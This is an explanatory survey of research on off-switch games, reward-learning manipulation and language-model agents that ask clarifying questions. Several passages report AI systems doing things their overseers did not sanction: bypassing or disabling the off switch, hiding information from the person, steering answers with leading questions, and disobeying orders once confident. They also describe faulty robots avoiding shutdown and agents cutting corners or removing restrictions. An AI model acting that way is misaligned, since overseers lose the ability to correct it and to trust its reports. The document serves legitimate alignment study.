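The simplest question a machine can ask is whether it may continue. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, analysed this question mathematically. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

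- act at once, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

If π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. By the theorem, Δ is then never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot thinks U could have either sign. Waiting avoids the harmful actions that the robot would take by acting at once and keeps the beneficial ones that it would lose by switching off.

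In the dining table example, suppose "off" means that the papers go into the cupboard. Using the chair instead saves 3 with probability 0.8 and loses 17 with probability 0.2. The incentive to wait is the smaller of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and 0.2 × 17 = 3.4, so it is 2.4, the same as the value of the question about B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the rule that free information never makes the best decision worse.

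If the person makes mistakes, Δ can be negative. One mistake in ten reduces it to 1.82 here, and a householder who approves half of all requests at random reduces it to −0.5. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction),

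where π′ measures how quickly the chance of approval rises with U, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if something unrelated to U, such as lightning, overruled it equally often. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the person is only partly rational, the robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its switch alone.

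Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it wait more and achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The theorem assumes that the robot and the person share a payoff, that the person knows what the action is worth, and that asking does not itself reduce that payoff. It also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's use of the switch.

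### People who see only part of the situation

Suppose the robot shuts the receipts in the cupboard, sends the householder a photograph of the closed door and asks whether this is all right. The householder would say "yes" whether the receipts were sorted or jumbled, so the answer should not change the robot's estimate of the probability that they are sorted. A robot that assumes the householder can see everything would record even a jumbled heap as acceptable. The robot should account for what the person can see, allow "I can't tell" as an answer and, if possible, open the cupboard door before taking the picture.

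*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has information that the other lacks. In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer has the old or the new version of the operating system, and the assistant knows which version the available code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

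| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The best strategy is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, which gives an average payoff of 1.75. Being asked then also tells the person that the code is new. The assistant should therefore sometimes bypass the off switch, even though the person is rational and wants the same outcome.

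The assistant can always ask without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to ask if it knows everything the person knows. Garber and colleagues show that the assistant may ask less when the person is better informed. In a variant with three operating systems, the assistant asks about both kinds of code when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but runs one kind without asking when the person knows the full number.

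Being able to communicate more also has an uneven effect on how often the assistant should ask. If it can pass on everything it has observed, always asking is optimal. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can change the best strategy from always asking to hardly ever asking. These results assume a single decision, a shared payoff, a rational person and free questions. Garber and colleagues report that Freedman and Gleave had already shown that the main results of the original off-switch game hold only if questions are free. Garber and colleagues also found that giving more information to a person who doesn't draw conclusions from being asked can make the outcome worse.

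A machine can also affect what the person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, asked whether an assistant with exactly the person's goals would ever hide information. They count an action as interference if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but leave the person better informed. They found three reasons such an assistant might interfere.

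An assistant may hide information from a person because it has no other way to tell them something. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person asks for a list of ten versions of a software package, and the assistant knows which ones will work on the computer. If it can only choose which versions to show, it should hide the ones that won't work, so that the person can pick any version on the list. This reason disappears if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send the person unlimited messages that take no time or effort. Emmons and colleagues expect it to persist in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. They also prove that, if its policy is judged as a whole, an assistant never has to interfere with what the person learns. In the example, someone who knows that the assistant hides only unusable versions learns more from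 the short list than from the full one.

Another reason is to find out what the person prefers. Suppose someone is choosing between two ordinary computers, and the assistant will later have to choose for them between an ordinary computer and one built for graphics processing. If the assistant disguises one of the present options as a graphics machine, it can learn from the person's choice which kind they prefer. This reason disappears if the person and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions, or if the person plays the game optimally, which could mean using the choice between two ordinary computers as a code. Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible.

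An assistant may also hide information to prevent mistakes. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings, one of which is worth nothing and the other either 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary only identifies the better setting. With β = 1 in the model of human error above, the person averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The person chooses more carelessly when the manual shows that the better setting is worth only 1, and this loses more than the extra care gains when it is worth 7.

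Interference does some harm even when it is well meant. In the experiments, a person chose among products after the assistant had hidden some of them. Hiding products conveyed what the assistant knew but destroyed information that only the person had. The assistant's incentive to hide products grew with the amount of private information it had.

### Steering the answer

A robot has a reason to influence an answer if its program treats the answer as defining the goal. Asking only about plan A, and using the cupboard after a "no", had an expected cost of 9.4 when the chance of a "yes" was 0.4.

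Suppose the robot asks, "You don't mind the papers staying where they are, do you?" and this wording raises the chance of a "yes" to 0.9. The calculated cost falls to 1 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.4, although the householder's wishes haven't changed. If everyone who would accept A says "yes", the 0.9 figure means that five out of six people who wouldn't accept it also say "yes". The robot then lays an unacceptable table half the time, so the true average cost is 17.4.

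A robot that models how answers arise would not make this mistake. After a "yes" to the leading question, the probability that A is acceptable is only 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. A would cost about 17.1 on average, so the robot would still use the cupboard. The leading question costs 1 to ask and has no value to the robot, while a neutral question is worth 1.6. If the wording made everyone say "yes", the answer would leave the probability at 0.4.

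*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives general conditions for avoiding this problem. The agent in the paper learns its reward function while acting on it. A learning process is any rule that assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions, given everything the agent has done and observed.

- The process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. Otherwise it is riggable.
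- It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't change, and the agent learns those facts by Bayes' rule.

The robot that takes answers at face value has a riggable process, because asking a leading question raises its average probability that A is acceptable from 0.4 to 0.9. For the robot that models how the answers are produced, the average after the same question is 0.9 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.4, which is what it was before the robot asked.

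Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if it wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

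Riggable processes can be worse. Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career. The child would ask the mother even if doing so reduced the value of either career by 1, since 10 − 1 is more than 1.

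They turned this into a small simulation. An agent could take money (the banker's reward) or a stethoscope (the doctor's reward), and could visit either parent first, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct. They compared a standard agent, which adopted the first answer it received, with a counterfactual agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked.

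| What the parents would say | Standard agent's behaviour | Reward it expects | Reward under the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", as the agent knows | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", as the agent knows | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
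| The same answer from both, unknown to the agent | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother for an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids an answer it could predict, because hearing it would replace half the banker's reward with the doctor's much smaller reward.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from this about what the other message would have been. However, the designers must decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be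 riggable.

Modelling the answers also has a limit, because the model has to be right about how people respond. Suppose the robot assumes only one in ten unwilling householders would give in to the leading question. After a "yes" it would give A a probability of 0.87 and leave the papers on the table. Emmons and colleagues also cite experiments in which training language models on human feedback taught them to mislead people.

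### Preferences that change

Most of these models fix the person's preferences at the start. Emmons et al. and Milli et al. both describe the reward parameters as static. But preferences can change, so even a truthful answer can go out of date. A householder who allowed papers on the chair last week may need it for a guest tonight.

If the preferences change for reasons unrelated to the robot, it can let old answers lose weight. Suppose the householder reliably says that B is acceptable. Suppose also that each day there is a 0.1 chance that circumstances change and the probability returns to 0.8. After n days, the probability that B is acceptable is

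0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ.

If a question costs 1, the robot should ask again after four days, when this has fallen to about 0.93. It might ask a little earlier, because the answer would also be useful on later evenings. Someone has to estimate how often the preferences change, and if the estimate is too high, the robot will ask too often.

The problem is harder when the robot's own behaviour changes what the householder wants. If a robot leaves papers on the table every night, the householder may eventually stop minding. If the aim is to satisfy whatever preferences people have at the end, the robot gains by making those preferences easier to satisfy. An accurate model of the householder's answers doesn't prevent this, because the later "yes" is sincere. If the robot serves only the original preferences, it will ignore people who have changed their minds for good reasons. The counterfactual method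 excludes the robot's influence by using the preferences the householder would have had without the robot. But this also excludes anything the householder has learned from living with it, such as the convenience of having the papers within reach. The robot can use Bayes' rule to track a changing preference, but the rule doesn't determine which version the robot should serve.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

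Under the off-switch theorem, the robot's willingness to stop depends on its uncertainty, which decreases as it learns. At the dining table, let p be the probability that papers on the chair are acceptable. If the householder never makes mistakes, the incentive to wait is 17(1 − p) once p is above 0.85, which approaches zero as p rises but never becomes negative. If the householder is wrong one time in ten, the incentive is negative once p is above about 0.98, even if asking is free. Two "yes" answers from this householder raise p from 0.8 to 0.997. If the householder then says "no", p falls only to 0.97, and the robot should calculate that the chair is still the better choice and carry on.

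The entry *updated deference* on the forum LessWrong makes this into a general objection to using uncertainty to keep machines under control. A machine might let people shut it down because they know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't, but it would do better still to learn that goal by observing them, and then it would have no further reason to defer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the objection came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, and was aimed at Russell's research centre. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded a closely related point, that a machine with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide.

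In this dispute, Russell argues that a machine that has correctly learned what people want should not obey every order. Milli and colleagues, with Russell as a co-author, studied a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. They proved that always obeying is optimal only if the person always gives the best order. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model can do better by inferring the person's preferences and sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the optimal orders. The more mistakes the person made, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying, although it took longer to learn.

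The off-switch paper adds that a switch can still be useful when the machine knows the person's preferences exactly. The person may know a fact about the world that the machine doesn't, and so may see that the machine's plan would be disastrous. This gives the machine a reason to keep listening only if it allows for the possibility that the person is better informed.

This defence works only if the machine is right when it stops deferring, but a machine can run out of evidence without finding the truth. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes one such case, in which a person's best action for the true goal is also a best action for another goal. Suppose the two goals start out equally likely, and the action is the single best one for the true goal but one of two tied for best for the other. Seeing the action then raises the probability of the true goal to at most 2/3, however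 rational the person is. That machine at least remains uncertain about the goal, whereas the one in Astral Codex Ten's illustration plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is uncertain only about which colour people would like.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that even a small chance of an error in a robot can make a person better off without it. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early form of the assistance game.) In Carey's example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to a person, who knows which, and a safe action is worth 1. The robot has a 0.1 chance of containing a sign error that makes it value the risky action at 2 or +54 instead. With that error, it takes the risky action whatever the person orders and whatever it learns about the person. The error and the bad outcome occur together 5% of the time, and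 the person then loses 50, for an average loss of 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person is better off without the robot.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot also calculates that continuing is worth more than stopping. Carey considers several repairs:

- Programming the robot to stop whenever someone presses the switch works, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch is available, it will.
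- A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down every time, even when it is working properly.
- A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing works only if avoiding the switch costs the robot something. If avoiding it brings even a slight gain, the robot avoids it.

The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to these cases because it requires the robot's beliefs about the person's preferences to be correct. Milli and colleagues' robots had the same weakness. When their model left out something the person cared about, they obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Suppose the householder tells the dining-table robot to carry the receipts in two trips. A robot that can't represent how the receipts are arranged counts only the extra effort. No preference it considers would make two trips the best choice, so it treats the instruction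 as a mistake and makes one trip. Including irrelevant features in the model did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it still ended up doing as well as possible.

Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few, and testing its model before trusting it. In their test, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks separately whether some set of preferences in its model would explain each one. If too many orders have no explanation, the robot keeps obeying. The test improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

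Carey replies that the test fails if the robot's model of actions is wrong too. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test and then do harm. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down. Carey instead proposes a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the program had serious errors. The robot would also need a reason to leave the module in place. He thinks such a system could be described within Russell's framework, but he leaves open how to give the robot that reason.

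## Language-model planners that ask

In most of the methods so far, a designer wrote the goal test or the list of possible goals. A language model can write either one from a spoken request. If the householder says "get the table ready for dinner", the model can infer that the table needs dishes and cutlery, and perhaps that the papers have to be cleared away. This saves the designer a lot of work, but the goal test is now a guess at what the householder meant, and an ordinary search program will treat it as correct.

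Language models also make asking easier. Most earlier programs could ask only about states, features or costs already in their models. A robot with a language model can ask "Do you still need these receipts tonight?" and use an answer such as "yes, and keep them in order", even if no designer gave it a feature for the order of the receipts.

### Goal tests written as code

In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write two short Python functions for each type of problem, a goal test and a successor function, which lists the states reachable in one action. A conventional search program then used these functions without calling the model again.

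In the 24 Game, for example, the player must use arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. GPT-4's goal test checks that the only number left is 24. A person who understood the problem and could read code checked each function and reported any errors to the model until the function was correct. The researchers repeated this five times for each type of problem.

| Problem | Test cases | Average attempts at the successor function | Average attempts at the goal test |
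|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Game | 1,362 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Small crosswords | 20 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Stacking blocks | 502 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Logical deduction | 4,000 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The human feedback mostly corrected programming mistakes. The crossword functions failed on invalid input, and in some of the block-stacking functions, changing a copy of a state also changed the original. Once the functions were correct, the search program solved every test case, although for the crosswords it was given ten possible answers to each clue, including the right one. It finished all 1,362 number games in 2 to 7 seconds, about as long as GPT-4 takes to reply once. Katz and colleagues estimate that calling GPT-4 for every state in the block-stacking problems would have taken 14 days and cost over $1,000, without guaranteeing correct answers.

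In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues replaced the human feedback with unit tests, which are small examples with known answers. In the 24 Game, the goal test should accept the state [24] and reject [24, 1], where the player still has a number to use. A goal test that only looks for a 24 would accept both. When a function fails a unit test, the program sends the model the failed example and asks it to explain the mistake and rewrite the function. The program also runs trial searches to look for impossible moves, and checks that the successor function finds all the moves it should.

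Cao and colleagues tried this with five models on five types of problem. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.0 to 5.8 calls, depending on the type of problem, where two is the minimum. GPT-4 had needed a similar 2.2 to 3.8 calls with human feedback. With all the checks in use, the best of five attempts solved every test case in 23 of the 25 combinations of model and problem. But in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing stones through a maze, one model's code passed the unit tests and solved none of the puzzles correctly, because it let the player walk through stones. An extra check that no two objects occupied the same square would have caught the error.

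A unit test for a goal is a question about the goal that someone has already answered. Anyone who knows the rules of the 24 Game can say whether [24, 1] is a solution, whereas only the householder can say whether a set table with papers on a chair is ready for dinner. Unit tests can therefore replace the programmer who corrects the code, but the robot still has to learn from the householder what the code should accept.

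Cao and colleagues call a goal test sound if it accepts only true goals, and complete if it accepts all of them. This suggests that a language model could supply a relaxed goal test by writing one strict test and one lenient test. The robot would treat a state as "unknown" if only the lenient test accepted it. The search guarantees would hold only if the strict test was sound and the lenient one complete.

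### Asking when several next steps are plausible

A language model can also help during the task, by suggesting what to do next. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. The model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
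2. The program presents the list to the model as a multiple-choice question and records the probability the model gives to each letter.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The probability a model gives to a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length. The multiple-choice format avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of single letters.

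Language models can be confident and wrong, so the program doesn't take the probabilities at face value. It sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the model's past performance. The designer collects N practice scenes in which the correct next step is known. For each one, the program calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the robot may fail in a share ε of cases, the program takes the score in position

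(N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up,

and calls it q. The threshold is 1 − q.

Suppose that in nine practice scenes the model gave the correct option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. For a success rate of 80%, the program takes the eighth score, 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. For 90%, it takes the ninth score, 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, and the threshold falls to 0.10. The robot must now decide what to do with the papers on the dining table.

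| Next step | Model's probability | Kept for 80% success | Kept for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put them in the cupboard | 0.45 | yes | yes |
| Put them on a chair | 0.35 | yes | yes |
| Leave them on the table | 0.12 | no | yes |
| Put them on the floor | 0.05 | no | no |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | no | no |

With the 80% target, the robot asks whether the papers should go in the cupboard or on a chair. With the 90% target, it also offers to leave them where they are.

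The method assumes that the nine practice scenes and the new scene are independent draws from one distribution. The new scene's score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so it is among the lowest eight at least 80% of the time. Whenever it is, the correct option reaches the threshold.

This 80% is an average over all the practice sets the designer might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 practice scenes and a stricter threshold. To be 99% confident that their practice set would give at least 85% success, they had to calibrate for about 89%. Labelling the 400 scenes took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. For longer tasks, the program scores each practice run by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

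The guarantee is that the robot will complete at least the chosen share of tasks, provided that:

- new scenes come from the same distribution as the practice scenes;
- the person always answers correctly, and supplies the right step if it isn't listed;
- the text given to the model describes the relevant objects correctly;
- the robot can physically carry out the step it chooses.

The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the method still chose correct steps at the target rate, but the robot would have needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the model they normally used.

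The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular request. A robot could get every request about dishes right and every request about papers wrong, and still meet an 80% target. The guarantee also weights all failures equally, so fetching the wrong cup counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target of 75%. They compared it with a simpler method that adds options to the list until the model's own probabilities for them add up to a chosen total.

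| Method | Plan correct | Task completed | Steps at which the robot asked | Trials in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate, but the robot interrupted the person in almost every trial. KnowNo does not penalize questions, so the designer chooses a failure rate and accepts however many questions that requires. A robot that calculated the value of information would skip a question if the options differed only slightly. In a separate kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct step 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, presumably because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct step.

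Later researchers built on this early system. *LBAP* (2024) calls it a basic baseline and adds an estimate of whether each proposed step is feasible.

### Keeping track of goals in a conversation

KnowNo makes a new list at every step. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead keeps a probability distribution over the person's goals and updates it during a conversation. Unlike in the assistance games described earlier, the set of possible goals is unlimited and can change as the person talks.

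GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue) extracts possible goals from a conversation and records them as sentences. It then prompts a language model to play users with different intentions, and uses the responses to estimate how probable each goal is. It doesn't need a large training dataset.

Suppose the robot thinks "clear the table" and "clear the table and keep the chairs free" are equally likely, and the householder says, "There'll be six of us tonight." If a simulated user with the second goal would say this half the time, and one with the first goal would say it a tenth of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the second goal to 0.83. If the householder later mentions that the receipts are in date order, the robot can add a goal about keeping them in order, which a fixed list of candidate goals wouldn't allow. Ma (2025) argues in an MIT thesis that goals in natural language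 capture people's preferences better.

But if nobody mentions the order of the receipts, the language model has to suggest the goal of keeping them in order. The robot also needs a way to check whether they are in order, because stating the goal doesn't provide that information.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD in a text-based grocery-shopping task and in a simulated household that the agent controlled through text. Human judges and a language model both rated it above a baseline that didn't explicitly track goals. However, the user profiles were synthetic, which may favour a method that works by simulating users. Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design* (2025) claims that the project "proved" that AI systems can track uncertainty about users' goals by asking clarifying questions, but tests with synthetic users are too weak to prove this.

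### Whether agents ask when they should

The systems above were designed to ask, but software agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, often have to decide for themselves whether to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they ask when a task description leaves out something important.

The study used 500 reports of real problems in Python software, each with tests that check whether a fix works. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each report that left out details such as error messages. It also played the user, answering questions from the full report. If the full report didn't contain the answer, GPT-4o replied that it didn't know.

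The agents almost never asked questions when given no instructions about asking. The researchers then gave each agent either a full or a shortened report, with one of three instructions. The neutral instruction allowed the agent to ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check carefully that it had all the information it needed, and the strong one described questions as critical to success. The first figure in each cell below is how often the agent asked about shortened reports. The second is how often it asked about full reports, when it had no need to.

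| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Only the two Claude Sonnet models became good at telling the two kinds of report apart. Llama asked about both equally often, Qwen never asked, and Deepseek asked less often when the instructions encouraged questions more strongly. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the test counted only questions in the first three turns.

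Needless questions would be a bigger problem than the table suggests if most requests were complete. Suppose only 10 requests in 100 leave out something important. With the moderate instruction, Claude Sonnet 3.5 would ask questions on about 9 of those 10, but also on about 22 of the other 90, so roughly 70% of its interruptions would be unnecessary. With the strong instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 would ask questions on about 8 incomplete requests and 3 complete ones.

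In another experiment, the agents had to ask questions about the shortened reports. The answers improved performance by up to 74% over the shortened reports alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with full reports, Deepseek 59% and Llama 54%. The true benefit may be larger, because some models could probably fill in missing details from their training data.

Asking more questions didn't always help. Qwen asked about six per task and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, with similar success. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change and then searched for them anyway. Deepseek asked for technical details that the user often didn't know. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find. Claude Sonnet 4 still took more steps when it asked questions, averaging 75 compared with 65 when it didn't. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that real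 users may be less cooperative than their simulated one.

Research from 2026 reports similar weaknesses. *LHAW* (2026), which studies long tasks, found that agents still could not reliably ask only when the information was worth the interruption. When information was missing, some cut corners or removed restrictions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models that were only prompted to ask either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

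Li and colleagues therefore train the model with two rewards. The first rewards good questions by comparing the probability that a separate, unchanging model gives to the correct final answer with and without the user's reply. If the reply raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, and if it makes no difference, the gain is zero. The second reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. Both rewards require training examples for which somebody already knows what the user meant.

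*Asking What Matters* (2026) applies a similar approach to software tasks. It measures how much each type of missing information affects an agent's success, then trains a model to ask about the types that matter. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent reports several measures of its uncertainty with every action.

An agent can also make an assumption and tell the user about it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, distinguishes agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and carry on, and agents that show no sign of noticing that information is missing. Stating an assumption works well when a mistake is easy to undo. The robot could put a few loose papers on a chair and say, "Tell me if you need the chair." It should still ask before moving the sorted receipts. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification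 in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) makes the same point about agents that use software tools, whose premature actions may be irreversible.

### Asking what someone wants and asking for permission

"Which files don't you need?" is a question about what the user wants, while "May I delete these files?" is a request for permission. An agent may need to ask only one of them. A robot told to put the papers in the cupboard knows the goal, but if the cupboard belongs to a lodger, it also needs the lodger's permission. A robot with permission to move anything in the room may still not know where the papers should go.

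Most of the systems above ask only the first kind of question. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified if the request and its context don't determine which actions the user intended. It recommends that the agent then ask for clarification or hold off acting. But a clear request can still call for an action that needs approval. If KnowNo's model is confident that the user wants some files deleted, only one option passes the threshold and the agent deletes them without asking.

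A better language model will need to ask fewer questions about what people want, because it will guess correctly more often. It will still need to ask for permission, since predicting that someone would agree is different from having their agreement. A designer therefore needs a separate rule for actions that require approval, however confident the model is. Zhang and colleagues use such a rule in their treatment of locked and unknown features, where the robot may not change an unknown feature until the user allows it.

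The robot should also interpret the answers differently. The householder may allow the papers on a chair for an hour but not want them there during dinner, so the robot shouldn't add that state to its confirmed goals. A refusal may only mean "not now", in which case the robot should keep the state among its possible goals. "Shall I put the papers in the cupboard?" could be a question about the goal or a request for permission, so after a "no" the robot wouldn't know whether to find another place or leave the papers alone. It should ask where the papers should go, then ask separately whether it may move them now. The language model also chooses the wording, so it can influence either answer with a leading question.
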